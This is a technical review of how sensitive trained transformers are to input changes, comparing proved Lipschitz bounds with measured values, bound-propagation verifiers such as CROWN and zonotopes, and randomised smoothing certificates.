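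Hahn and Rofin then trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. On strings of 25 bits, the blowup rose sharply just as the models learned PARITY. It then kept rising exponentially while weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made the weights smaller. In models trained on less sensitive tasks, such as reporting the first bit or the majority, the blowup did not visibly grow with length. They also proved that, on long inputs, tiny random changes to the weights destroy a highly sensitive solution, which helps explain why training rarely finds one.

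## How sensitive are trained transformers, and what do global certificates guarantee for them?

On ordinary inputs, trained transformers are far less sensitive than their proved bounds allow. In the few large models that researchers have measured, the slopes are in the hundreds, while the bounds can have more than two hundred digits. A global certificate based on such a bound is correct, but its radius is too small to contain any altered input that a computer could store. Tighter bounds would help less than the gap suggests, because small changes to the input do overturn the predictions of ordinarily trained models.

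### Attention layers in BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constants of attention layers on text from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. They used BERT, both in its usual form and with a mask that hides later tokens, and GPT-2, both trained and with random weights. Each model has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 coordinates per token. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, Castin and colleagues cut out ten non-overlapping passages, ran them through the model and recorded the vectors that reached the attention layer.

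The local constant at such an input is the spectral norm of the layer's Jacobian J. For 100 tokens, J has 76,800 rows and as many columns, or nearly six billion entries. Power iteration estimates the norm without writing out J. It starts from a random vector u of length 1, computes Ju and then Jᵀ(Ju), rescales the result to length 1 and repeats with that as the new u. Each round turns u further towards the direction that the layer stretches most, so the length of Ju approaches the spectral norm. That length can never exceed the norm, so stopping early can only underestimate it.

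On text, the local Lipschitz constant grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. From 2 to 100 tokens, that is an increase by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 7.1 for √n growth. Castin and colleagues saw similar growth in BERT and in the randomly initialised GPT-2, in early and middle layers, with and without the mask. At 131,072 tokens, n^(1/4) is about 19 and √n is about 362, but the trend is untested at that length, which is more than a thousand times that of any passage in the experiment.

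Castin and colleagues then looked for inputs on which the same layers are steeper. Gradient ascent on the local constant worked poorly because it kept getting stuck. Inputs modelled on their theoretical example, in which one token differs from many identical ones, worked better, and on these the local constant grew with √n. For the two BERT models, the token vectors had lengths of about 15.5 and 21.5, close to the averages for real text. For the random GPT-2, they had to use a length of 100 instead of the 27.7 they found on text, because shorter vectors gave slower growth. They also fed the constructed vectors directly into the attention layer, so the experiment doesn't show that any text would produce them.

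In the trained GPT-2, however, local constants on ordinary text could grow faster than √n. Castin and colleagues trace this to GPT-2's learned position vectors, which make the average length of token vectors after normalisation depend on the length of the passage. Layer normalisation fixes the spread of a token vector's coordinates, but the learned scale then weights some coordinates more than others, so the final lengths can still differ. The paper's upper bound grows with √n only while the maximum vector length R stays fixed. If R also rises, the factor R² in the bound allows faster growth. The measurement therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does mean that n^(1/4) growth is not a general law for trained transformers.

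### How far the attention bounds are from the measured values

Yudin and colleagues compared bounds with exact Jacobian norms for the attention heads of ViT-B, a smaller relative of ViT-L, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They averaged the bounds over the whole validation set and the exact norms over 100 images. The bound based on attention weights was closer to the exact norm than earlier bounds, including the one by Castin and colleagues. Another earlier bound contains the factor n(n + 1) for n tokens, which is about 10,000 for 100 tokens. The comparison somewhat favours the new bound because they had trained this model with a penalty that keeps that bound's softmax term small.

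In the ViT-L heads that Yudin and colleagues examined, the new bound's softmax term, p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), was only slightly larger than the softmax's true local Lipschitz constant. Most of the bound's looseness therefore probably comes from other steps, such as multiplying the norms of the tokens and the weight matrices as if their worst cases always coincided.

Exact norms take much more computation as inputs get longer, because the number of entries in the Jacobian grows with the square of the number of tokens. For the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles both images and text, Yudin and colleagues turned each of 100 images into about 1,500 tokens. Their bound was again the lowest, but they did not compute the exact norms because that would have taken too much computation. We therefore don't know how close their bound is to the exact norm for that model.

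### Measurements on whole models

A whole model can be much less or much more sensitive than its attention layers suggest, because the layers' effects can cancel or reinforce one another. Yudin and colleagues therefore also used power iteration on all the blocks of ViT-B together, at each test image of CIFAR-100. They left out the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors.

One experiment compared ordinary training with two kinds of penalty. The first, from an earlier method called Specformer, penalises large singular values of the query, key and value matrices because these values appear in many proved bounds. It hardly changed the model's average Jacobian norm. The second penalises a softmax term that depends on the attention weights for the actual images, and it reduced the norm considerably. Penalising the terms of a worst-case bound can therefore leave the model about as sensitive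 as before on the images it receives.

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) measured the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the embedding to the last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, the vector that the output matrix turns into scores. For one short prompt, it was about 615, so a small change in the embedding along the steepest direction changes the last hidden state by about 615 times as much. One prompt is too few to give a typical value, but the global Lipschitz constant of this part of the model must be at least about 615.

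### Why the measurements and the proofs do not meet

The global Lipschitz constant is the largest slope anywhere, so it is at least as large as any measured slope and no larger than any proved upper bound. For a large transformer, these two limits can be too far apart to estimate the constant well.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks, each with 32 attention heads, 128-dimensional keys and 4,096-dimensional tokens. For an attention sub-layer of this shape, Emadi's formula gave a bound of about 7 million, even with the optimistic assumption that every weight matrix has spectral norm 1. Multiplying over 32 blocks gives

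(7 · 10⁶)³² ≈ 10²¹⁹,

before counting any feed-forward layer. The measured value is 615. Nobody could tell from these two numbers whether the true constant is a thousand or has a hundred digits.

More measurements on text would not settle how sensitive a trained transformer is, because real prompts occupy isolated points in the space of input vectors and the network can be steep between them, as the three-token example showed. An optimiser can search for steep places, but it may fail to find inputs that are known to be steeper, as Castin and colleagues found even for a single layer.

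Closing the gap from above would require an analysis that follows how the layers interact, instead of multiplying their worst cases.

### A certificate from a bound of 10²⁶⁴

Newhouse and colleagues report a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ for a language model with 145 million parameters. Suppose that the model's favourite next token leads the runner-up by a score margin of 10. After the softmax, the favourite is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the runner-up. The certified radius is

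10 / (√2 · 10²⁶⁴) ≈ 7 · 10⁻²⁶⁴,

or nearly 10⁻²⁶³. Measuring distances in another norm could change this figure by a few powers of ten, which makes no practical difference.

The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so that format cannot store a radius of 10⁻²⁶³. The 64-bit format can, but adding 10⁻²⁶³ to an ordinary coordinate has no effect. The next 64-bit number above 0.01 is about 2 · 10⁻¹⁸ away, and the next 32-bit number is about 10⁻⁹ away. Unless some coordinates are almost exactly zero, the original input is therefore the only one in the certified ball that the computer can represent, which makes the guarantee trivial.

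A margin of 10 is also generous. Islam and colleagues recorded the margin at the end of each prompt for two models. The prompts came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Prompts | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 from TruthfulQA | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 from AdvBench | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 from TruthfulQA | 0.98 |
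| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 from AdvBench | 0.62 |

With a logit margin of 0.6, the most probable token is only 1.8 times as probable as the second most probable. At that margin, a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives a certified radius of about 4 · 10⁻²⁶⁵.

For all but extremely small input changes, a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is weaker than a bound derived from the last layers alone. Suppose a model ends with RMSNorm on 4,096 coordinates, with a scale of 1, followed by an output matrix of spectral norm 10. The normalised vector has length at most 64, so the score vector has length at most 640, and the score vectors for any two inputs differ by at most 1,280. The Lipschitz bound improves on this only when the inputs are less than about 10⁻²⁶¹ apart.

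### Would a better bound be enough?

For some networks, the certificate is weak largely because the bound is loose, and a sharper proof could make it useful. In the small image classifier that Tsuzuku and colleagues studied, the bound was about 40 times the estimated global constant. Using the constant itself would have raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to about 0.5.

A transformer's exact global Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest point in the whole input space. The 24-block transformer described earlier has a true constant of 10¹²⁰, so no proof can give it a smaller global bound, even though its output changes fairly slowly on inputs of ordinary size. Trained pre-norm models have the same kind of steep region near tokens whose coordinates have little spread, so their exact constants may be very large too, although the measurements can't confirm this.

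A local analysis avoids that problem by ignoring distant inputs, but it cannot avoid adversarial examples. Suppose an attack changes an input by a distance d and the prediction changes. A certified radius at that input larger than d would be false, because it would promise that no such change exists. The attack therefore limits every valid certificate for that model and input, whatever proof produced it. It also gives a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. If the original margin was M, then

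L ≥ M / (√2 · d),

since a smaller constant would have ruled the attack out.

This limit is very low for ordinarily trained vision transformers. The ViT-B that Yudin and colleagues attacked classified only 2.12% of CIFAR-100 images correctly when the attack could change each colour value by up to 2/255, or about 0.008. No method can certify a robust accuracy above 2.12% for this model at that distance in the maximum norm. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colours, such a change has a Euclidean length of at most 0.43. So for nearly 98% of the images, either the model misclassifies the unaltered image or its certified Euclidean radius cannot exceed 0.43.

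The limit applies to each model separately, so a model trained to resist attacks may have a much larger radius. The majority vote used in randomised smoothing may too, because it is a different classifier from the underlying network.

The figures for Llama-3.1-8B support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Certifying a radius of 0.01 in embedding space requires a Lipschitz constant of at most about 700 when the margin is 10, and at most 42 when it is 0.6. The part of Llama before the output matrix has a constant of at least 615. Even a perfect global bound would therefore be too large to certify this radius at typical margins, such as 0.6, unless the output matrix shrank the steepest directions about fifteenfold. Tightening the bound from 10²¹⁹ to its true value might not produce a useful certificate for this model.

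### Papers that assume a Lipschitz constant

Some recent work on language models draws practical conclusions from proofs that leave a Lipschitz constant as a symbol. Whether those conclusions follow depends on the constant's size and how much it varies between inputs.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) proposes a way to detect false answers that a model gives confidently and repeatedly. The idea is that a small change to the weights disturbs a memorised error more than a well-supported fact. Measuring this directly requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. The method instead adds random noise to the prompt's embedding and measures how the gradient of the loss with respect to the last block's weights changes.

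To connect the two, they assume that the blocks before the last one have a local Lipschitz constant K, and they call this a standard assumption. They derive the approximate inequality

gradient after noise ≤ λ · (‖W‖ · K / ‖h‖) · size of the noise,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, W is a weight matrix in the last block and h is the vector that enters it. They conclude that the gradient mainly reflects λ, the sharpness they want to detect.

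The assumption is harmless, because a transformer with a positive ε in its normalisation layers has a finite local Lipschitz constant around every input. But the conclusion also requires K/‖h‖ to be similar for true and false answers, which the derivation doesn't establish. If K is ten times as large for one question as for another, the inequality allows a tenfold difference in the gradient even when λ is the same. The inequality also gives only an upper bound, so a large λ doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

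The noise may also be too large for the derivation, which replaces the network with its Jacobian, an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. The main experiments use noise of magnitude 0.1. If this is the standard deviation of each coordinate, the noise on a token with 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 6.4. K would then have to hold over a region of that size, but the Jacobian at the original prompt gives little information about the slopes further away. The theorem also assumes that the gradient before adding noise is zero, but the detection score includes the length of that gradient as a factor, so the score would be zero wherever the theorem applied exactly.

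None of this affects the measurements. Liew and colleagues tested three language models on four sets of questions, and their score separated right from wrong answers better than six other methods in all 12 combinations of model and question set. With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a wrong answer had about an 81% chance of scoring higher than a right one, compared with 72% for the best alternative. They also computed λ directly and found a correlation of 0.855 with their score. This correlation is better evidence for the link to sharpness than the inequality is, and it doesn't depend on K. The paper supports the score as an empirical detector of wrong answers, but it doesn't prove a limit on how often the detector errs.

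The Lipschitz constant plays a more direct part in Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. They seek certificates against random changes to a prompt, such as typing errors or a different layout. In the simplest version, noise changes each of n input coordinates independently by at most c, and one of the model's scores has Lipschitz constant γ. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − φ, the score changes by no more than

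C + c · γ · √(2n · ln(2m/φ))

on any of m given inputs. Here C is a limit on the average shift that the noise causes in the score at any of these inputs. The other term limits how far the score strays from that average.

For 4,096 coordinates, 200 inputs and a failure probability of 5%, the second term is about 271cγ. If γ is a constant in Euclidean distance, the definition of a Lipschitz constant already gives a tighter bound. The noise has a length of at most c√n = 64c, so the score can change by at most 64cγ, with certainty and for every input. If γ instead refers to the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, the definition gives a bound of 4,096cγ, and the formula can improve on it. In either case, substituting a bound like 10²⁶⁴ for γ makes the certificate vacuous.

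The direct limit also constrains the average shift C, because an average change cannot exceed the largest possible change. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small Lipschitz constant γ does not ensure robustness if C is large, but a small enough γ rules out a large C. Their point is sounder for models whose γ is unknown or very large, where reducing C may be easier than reducing γ. They reduce C by subtracting a constant from a score, and some choices of that constant improved accuracy on altered prompts in an example task. Measuring that improvement doesn't require a value for γ.

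Zhou and colleagues also give a version for functions that are not Lipschitz. It replaces the second term with √(Vm/φ), where V is an upper limit on the variance of the change in the score. For the same 200 inputs and 5% failure probability, the new term is 63 standard deviations. A standard deviation of 0.1 would give a limit of 6.3, about ten times the average margins in Llama-3.1-8B. V must be a proved limit. An estimate from running the model on random variations of a prompt has to allow for the chance that the sample missed rare, large changes.

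## Can a transformer be verified around one input without a global bound?

A verifier, a program that proves properties of a network, can show that a small transformer keeps its prediction throughout a region around one input. This doesn't require a global or local Lipschitz constant. The guarantee covers only that region. Current methods also lose precision quickly as the network gets deeper or the region gets larger, so whole-model certificates have largely been limited to small networks.

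### Why a bounded region is enough

Very large tokens and tokens whose entries are nearly equal prevent useful global bounds, but a verifier can ignore them if its region contains none. In a bounded region, every query, key and value is bounded, so every attention score is too. The outputs of softmax and layer normalisation are bounded for any input.

Bound propagation carries these limits through the network layer by layer to the class scores. If the lower limit on the predicted class's lead over every other class is above zero, no input in the region changes the prediction. Repeating the calculation with larger and smaller regions gives a certified radius. For encoders, the type of transformer used in BERT, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) addresses both checking a given radius and searching for the largest one that passes.

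### One attention head, step by step

In one example, an attention head has all weights equal to 1 and takes two tokens, each a single number. The second token stays at 2. The first token, x, starts at 1 and may move by up to 0.5 in either direction. Its query, key and value all equal x, so its score is x² with itself and 2x with the other token. Its output is a weighted average of x and 2. Since x is the only unknown, the true range of the output is easy to compute. It runs from 1.52 to 1.84.

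Interval bound propagation stores only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity:

- **Queries and keys.** Both lie between 0.5 and 1.5.
- **Scores.** Multiplying the limits puts x² between 0.25 and 2.25, and 2x between 1 and 3.
- **Softmax.** With two tokens, the weights depend only on the difference between the scores, x² − 2x. The intervals allow anything from 0.25 − 3 = −2.75 to 2.25 − 1 = 1.25. The weight on the first token can then be anything from 0.06 to 0.78, and the weight on the second from 0.22 to 0.94.
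- **Weighted sum.** Multiplying each weight by its value and adding the results gives an output between 0.48 and 3.05.

An output of 3.05 is impossible, because an average of x and 2 cannot exceed 2. The calculation allowed both weights to be large at once, although they must sum to 1. Enforcing that constraint narrows the range to between 0.83 and 1.97. Most of the remaining error comes from the scores. Since x² and 2x rise together, x² − 2x stays between −1 and −0.75, but bounding each score separately ignores that relationship.

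Linear bounds do record it. They keep each quantity between two linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. Queries, keys and values are already linear in the tokens, but the product of a query and a key is not. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, bound a product xy, with x between l and u and y between l′ and u′, by

l′x + ly − ll′ ≤ xy ≤ u′x + ly − lu′.

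The lower bound follows from (x − l)(y − l′) ≥ 0 and the upper bound from (x − l)(u′ − y) ≥ 0. In the example both factors are x, so

x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ 2x − 0.75.

Subtracting 2x puts the difference between the scores between −1.75 and −0.75. The upper limit is now exact.

Using the upper ends of the intervals instead of the lower ones gives a second lower bound with the same average error over all x and y. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that any mixture of the two bounds also has this average error, so a verifier can choose the mixture that suits the property being proved. An equal mixture gives x² ≥ 2x − 1.25, which raises the lower limit on the difference to −1.25.

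| Method | Difference between scores | Weight on first token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2.75 to 1.25 | 0.06 to 0.78 | 0.48 to 3.05 |
| Intervals, weights sum to 1 | −2.75 to 1.25 | 0.06 to 0.78 | 0.83 to 1.97 |
| Linear bounds of Shi and colleagues | −1.75 to −0.75 | 0.15 to 0.32 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Linear bounds, equal mixture | −1.25 to −0.75 | 0.22 to 0.32 | 1.52 to 1.89 |
| True range | −1 to −0.75 | 0.27 to 0.32 | 1.52 to 1.84 |

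The rows for linear bounds apply the exact softmax to the difference, which makes the method look better than it is. Shi and colleagues instead bound the exponentials, their sum, its reciprocal and the final products one after another, and each step adds some error.

Even the true range of weights would not give the true range of outputs. Combining the smallest weight, 0.27, with the largest x, 1.5, gives an output of 1.87, but no input produces this combination because that weight occurs only at x = 1. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) identifies treating where a head attends separately from what it reads as a source of error that better score intervals cannot remove.

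The softmax step can be bounded exactly when the score intervals are given and the values are fixed. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) proved in *Vertex-Softmax* that the extreme outputs then occur with every score at one end of its interval. To find the largest output, one sorts the tokens by value and tries each cut-off, setting the scores of tokens above it to their maximum and the rest to their minimum. Ten tokens therefore require 11 checks instead of 1,024. No valid bound that uses only the score intervals can be tighter. In the example, this method gives the same upper limit of 1.97 as the second row, so any further improvement must come from the links between the scores, or between scores and values.

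### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Suppose the prediction in the example changes only if the output reaches 1.9. The output never exceeds 1.84, so the prediction is safe. The equal mixture proves this because its limit of 1.89 is below 1.9, but the bounds of Shi and colleagues do not, because their limit is 1.93.

All the methods in the table are incomplete verifiers, so when one fails to prove robustness, the network may not be robust or the bound may be too loose. A complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Both kinds are sound, at least in exact arithmetic, so they never certify a region in which the prediction changes.

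Branch and bound can make an incomplete method more precise. It splits the region, bounds each part separately and splits again wherever the bound is still too loose. In the example, when the range of x is split at 1, the limit given by Shi and colleagues' bounds falls to 1.78 for the left half and 1.87 for the right. Both are below 1.9, so one split is enough to prove that the prediction is safe.

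Splitting is much harder when the input has more coordinates. Halving the range of every coordinate in a 768-dimensional token would create 2⁷⁶⁸ parts. Verifiers can instead split quantities inside the network, such as attention scores, but they may still need exponentially many parts.

A different algorithm probably wouldn't remove this difficulty. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but there is probably no efficient method that always decides whether one exists, just as there is probably none for computing the exact Lipschitz constant. The same problem applies to transformers with ReLU feed-forward layers.

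Attention is hard to verify even without those layers. Ataei proved that computing the worst case for one head is NP-hard with only two tokens, if both can move within boxes (regions that limit each coordinate separately). This is because the score between them can encode the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. When the score can vary over a range between 1.12 and 2, no efficient algorithm can always approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's full range, unless P = NP.

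These results describe the hardest cases, and a particular trained head may be easier. If the token whose output is being checked stays fixed, each score depends on only one moving token, and the exact worst case is efficient to compute when the tokens move within boxes or ellipsoids. Ataei computed it for the heads of GPT-2 small in a median of 0.13 seconds.

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) uses an exact method to search for the smallest input change that alters a whole transformer's prediction. The method is mixed-integer programming, which optimises over continuous quantities and yes-or-no choices together. The paper also replaces the softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative. Huang and colleagues use an incomplete method because they say exact ones don't yet scale to transformers the size of BERT.

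### Linear bounds for whole transformers

Shi and colleagues built what they describe as the first robustness verifier for transformers. They trained sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, four attention heads and 256 coordinates per token on Yelp reviews and on film reviews from SST. They left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because the available methods could not verify them tightly.

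The verifier searches for the largest r at which it can certify that the prediction stays the same when one word's vector moves by a Euclidean distance of up to r. For comparison, Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the prediction. No valid certified radius can exceed that distance. The table gives averages over ten Yelp examples and all word positions.

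| Layers | Nearest word that changes the prediction | Certified radius, linear bounds | Certified radius, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 3.1 · 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 2.2 · 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7.1 · 10⁻¹⁰ |

The interval radius shrinks by a factor of 300 or more with each added layer, much like a radius computed by multiplying layer-wise Lipschitz bounds. Linear bounds do far better, but their radius still falls from 48% of the distance to the nearest such word to 7%. That distance hardly changes, which suggests that most of the decline comes from the verifier. On SST, the radius falls more slowly, from 69% of the distance to 29%.

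Part of the advantage comes from the direction of the calculation. A backward pass starts with the quantity to be bounded and substitutes the bounds for each earlier layer, so positive and negative weights can cancel before the verifier computes numerical limits. A forward pass adds up the errors using the absolute values of the weights. But going backward through attention requires a lot of computation because every output position depends on every input position, so Shi and colleagues work forward inside attention and backward elsewhere. In a test on smaller models, this took about 25 seconds, compared with 140 to 180 for a fully backward pass, and produced almost the same radii.

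The verified model also used a modified layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With the usual division, the average certified radius of the one-layer Yelp model was 0.13% of the distance to the nearest word that changed the prediction, compared with 48% for the modified model. Accuracy was 91.7% with the division and 91.5% without it.

The division is hard to bound tightly because the verifier bounds each coordinate's squared distance from the mean separately. If a coordinate might equal the mean, its squared distance might be zero. When this is true of many coordinates, the verifier has to allow for a token with almost no spread, which normalisation would scale up enormously. There may be no input in the region that brings all those coordinates to the mean at once, but the separate bounds cannot rule it out.

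Removing the division makes the local certificate far stronger, but it also removes the limit on the inputs to attention. The argument that a pre-norm transformer has a global Lipschitz constant depends on that limit, so it no longer holds. The certificate applies only to the altered model, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to deploy that model.

### Zonotopes and tighter relaxations

A zonotope is another way to keep track of connections between quantities. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as the set of points reached from a centre by moving along each of several directions, called generators, by any amount between −1 and 1. In the two-token example, x = 1 + 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1. The scores are then

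x² = 1 + e + 0.25e² and 2x = 2 + e.

Their difference is −1 + 0.25e². The linear terms cancel, and e² lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and −0.75, which is its true range. In a larger network, the verifier replaces each product of uncertain terms with a new generator, so the number of generators keeps growing. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), practical verifiers stay fast by limiting this number, for example by projecting some generators out, which loses precision.

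An ordinary zonotope suits changes that have a separate limit for each coordinate. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extends the zonotope to changes with a limit on their Euclidean length or on the sum of their absolute values. Its verifier, DeepT, certified average radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. The paper also uses DeepT to certify long texts in which any word may be replaced by a synonym.

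By contrast, Huang and colleagues credit DeepT with a notable gain in efficiency but say it does not verify more than the backward version of Shi and colleagues' method. The two assessments may refer to different baselines, since Shi and colleagues' method has both a fully backward version and a faster mixed one. The factor of 28 therefore may not hold against every linear-bound method.

Later work has mostly tightened individual steps. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives better bounds for the softmax and verifies a significantly larger share of 500 test images of handwritten digits on three networks with self-attention. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi add their exact softmax step to a linear-bound verifier. On attention models for three sets of small images, the resulting verifier matches or beats branch-and-bound baselines with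 a fraction of the computation.

Huang and colleagues instead adjust the bounds on query-key products during verification. They report verifying 85% of the instances that existing methods could not, and their output intervals are tighter by a margin that grows with depth. As the change from 1.93 to 1.89 in the two-token example shows, a modest improvement can turn a failed proof into a successful one.

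### How tight are the bounds on GPT-2?

Ataei tested verifiers on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, one head at a time. Each of the first five token vectors in a prompt could move by up to a fixed percentage of its length, measured after layer normalisation. The verifiers bounded how far the head's output could move in one direction. The table shows the median error over five prompts, as a multiple of the output's actual range of movement. CROWN is a standard linear-bound method, and α-CROWN also optimises the slopes of its bounds. The conic certificate is Ataei's own method and bounds the products of tokens and attention weights jointly.

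| Change allowed | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

Interval bounds are useless even for the smallest change. CROWN's error is within 10% of the output's range for changes of 0.1%, but more than twice the range for changes of 1%. Ataei's method stays within 10% but is much slower. It takes a median of 22 seconds per head for the fifth token and 382 seconds for the thirteenth, while CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for the fifth.

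Branch and bound reduces the error further. Ataei split the ranges of individual attention scores and solved 24 subproblems per head. For one prompt and changes of 1%, this lowered the median error from 8.7% of the output's range to 2.0%. If the attending token can also vary, splitting the scores cannot always remove all the error, because it doesn't narrow the tokens' ranges.

Raising the number of slope-optimisation steps in α-CROWN from 20 to 500 changed its median error, relative to that of the conic certificate, by less than 0.1%. Ataei attributes the looseness to bounding one operation at a time. Every method that does this adds up the operations' worst cases, even if no single input produces them together. For example, when a token with d coordinates moves by a distance ρ, the quadratic part of the change in its variance inside layer normalisation is at most ρ²/d. Bounding the coordinates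 separately gives (d − 1)ρ²/d, which is 767 times as large in GPT-2 small.

To see how this affects a whole block, Ataei subtracted the linear approximation from the block's response and bounded the curved part that remained. Adding up the separate worst cases predicted a median overestimate of about 140 times. For changes of up to 0.1%, CROWN's bounds were another 1.3 to 2.3 times larger. These factors apply only to the curved part, which is small for small changes. But each block passes its enlarged region on to the next, where the curved part matters more.

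The results for single heads therefore don't combine into a certificate for GPT-2. Each one assumes that the tokens reaching the head stay within a given distance of their original values. In the full model, that distance depends on how tightly the verifier bounds the earlier blocks. It would have to stay very small, because a change of 1% allows the attention weight on some token to vary by a factor of about 14 in a typical head.

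A proof for one review does not cover any other, so a deployed system would have to run the verifier again for every new input. Brau and colleagues judge that even incomplete verifiers are not yet fast enough for real-time use.

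## Which guarantees need no assumption about the network?

Randomised smoothing can certify a prediction without any assumption about the network, because taking a majority vote over noisy copies of the input limits how fast the result can change. It therefore works equally well for a transformer with a Lipschitz constant of 10²⁶⁴ and for one with no Lipschitz constant. However, each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network, accuracy falls, and there is a small chance that a certificate is false.

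### From votes to a radius

Call the original network the base classifier. Gaussian noise adds to each coordinate of the input an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to pick under this noise. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed prediction stays the same for every change of the input shorter than

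R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25 · 4.65 = 1.16.

The base classifier can be any function, even a random one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the method as a black box because, for a given noise level, the certificate depends on the network only through the vote probabilities.

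The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A picture from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, usually enters a network as 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, roughly 170 times the radius of 1.16. But only the part of the noise along the direction of the attacker's change affects the calculation, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.5.

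### Why the network's own Lipschitz constant drops out

Suppose a base classifier takes a single number x and answers A when x is at least 0 and B otherwise. It has no Lipschitz constant because its output jumps at 0. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to x, the probability of A is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability has no jump, and applying Φ⁻¹ to it gives x/σ, which has slope 1/σ.

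Salman, Yang and colleagues proved in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) that for any base classifier h that maps inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of h's average under the noise has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

To see why, let h be 1 wherever the base classifier picks a given class and 0 elsewhere, and let p be the average of h under noise around x. Choose a direction, and let z be the part of the noise along it, in units of σ. As x moves in that direction, p changes at the rate

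(1/σ) · average of (h · z).

For a fixed p, this average is largest when h is 1 on exactly the noise vectors with the highest z, so the worst base classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. The average then equals the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(p). The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1 divided by that density, so the two cancel and leave 1/σ.

The radius follows as it does for ordinary Lipschitz certificates. A change of length ‖δ‖ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of any other class's probability by at most the same amount. Class A therefore remains the most probable class as long as 2‖δ‖/σ is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B).

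Applying Φ⁻¹ also gives a larger radius than working with the probabilities directly. The slope of the probabilities is at most about 0.4/σ, and using that limit everywhere would give a radius of only 0.61 in the example. The slope can reach the limit only at p = 0.5 and is much smaller when p is near 0 or 1.

Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius R cannot be improved if the vote probabilities are the only information about the network. For every change longer than R, some base classifier has the same probabilities but a different smoothed prediction. Earlier proofs, including one based on differential privacy, gave smaller radii. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with the same small vision transformer architecture. Both models were about 81% accurate. Gaussian smoothing certified 75.75% of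 the images at a radius of 0.05, while a version with Laplace noise and a privacy-based certificate certified 51.65%.

### Estimating the votes

For a large network, nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
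3. From the count, compute a lower limit on p_A that is valid with probability 99.9%.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the candidate was chosen for doing well on the first set, so reusing that set would bias the count. The formula in the last step is simpler because it assumes the worst case for p_B, in which a single rival receives all the remaining votes.

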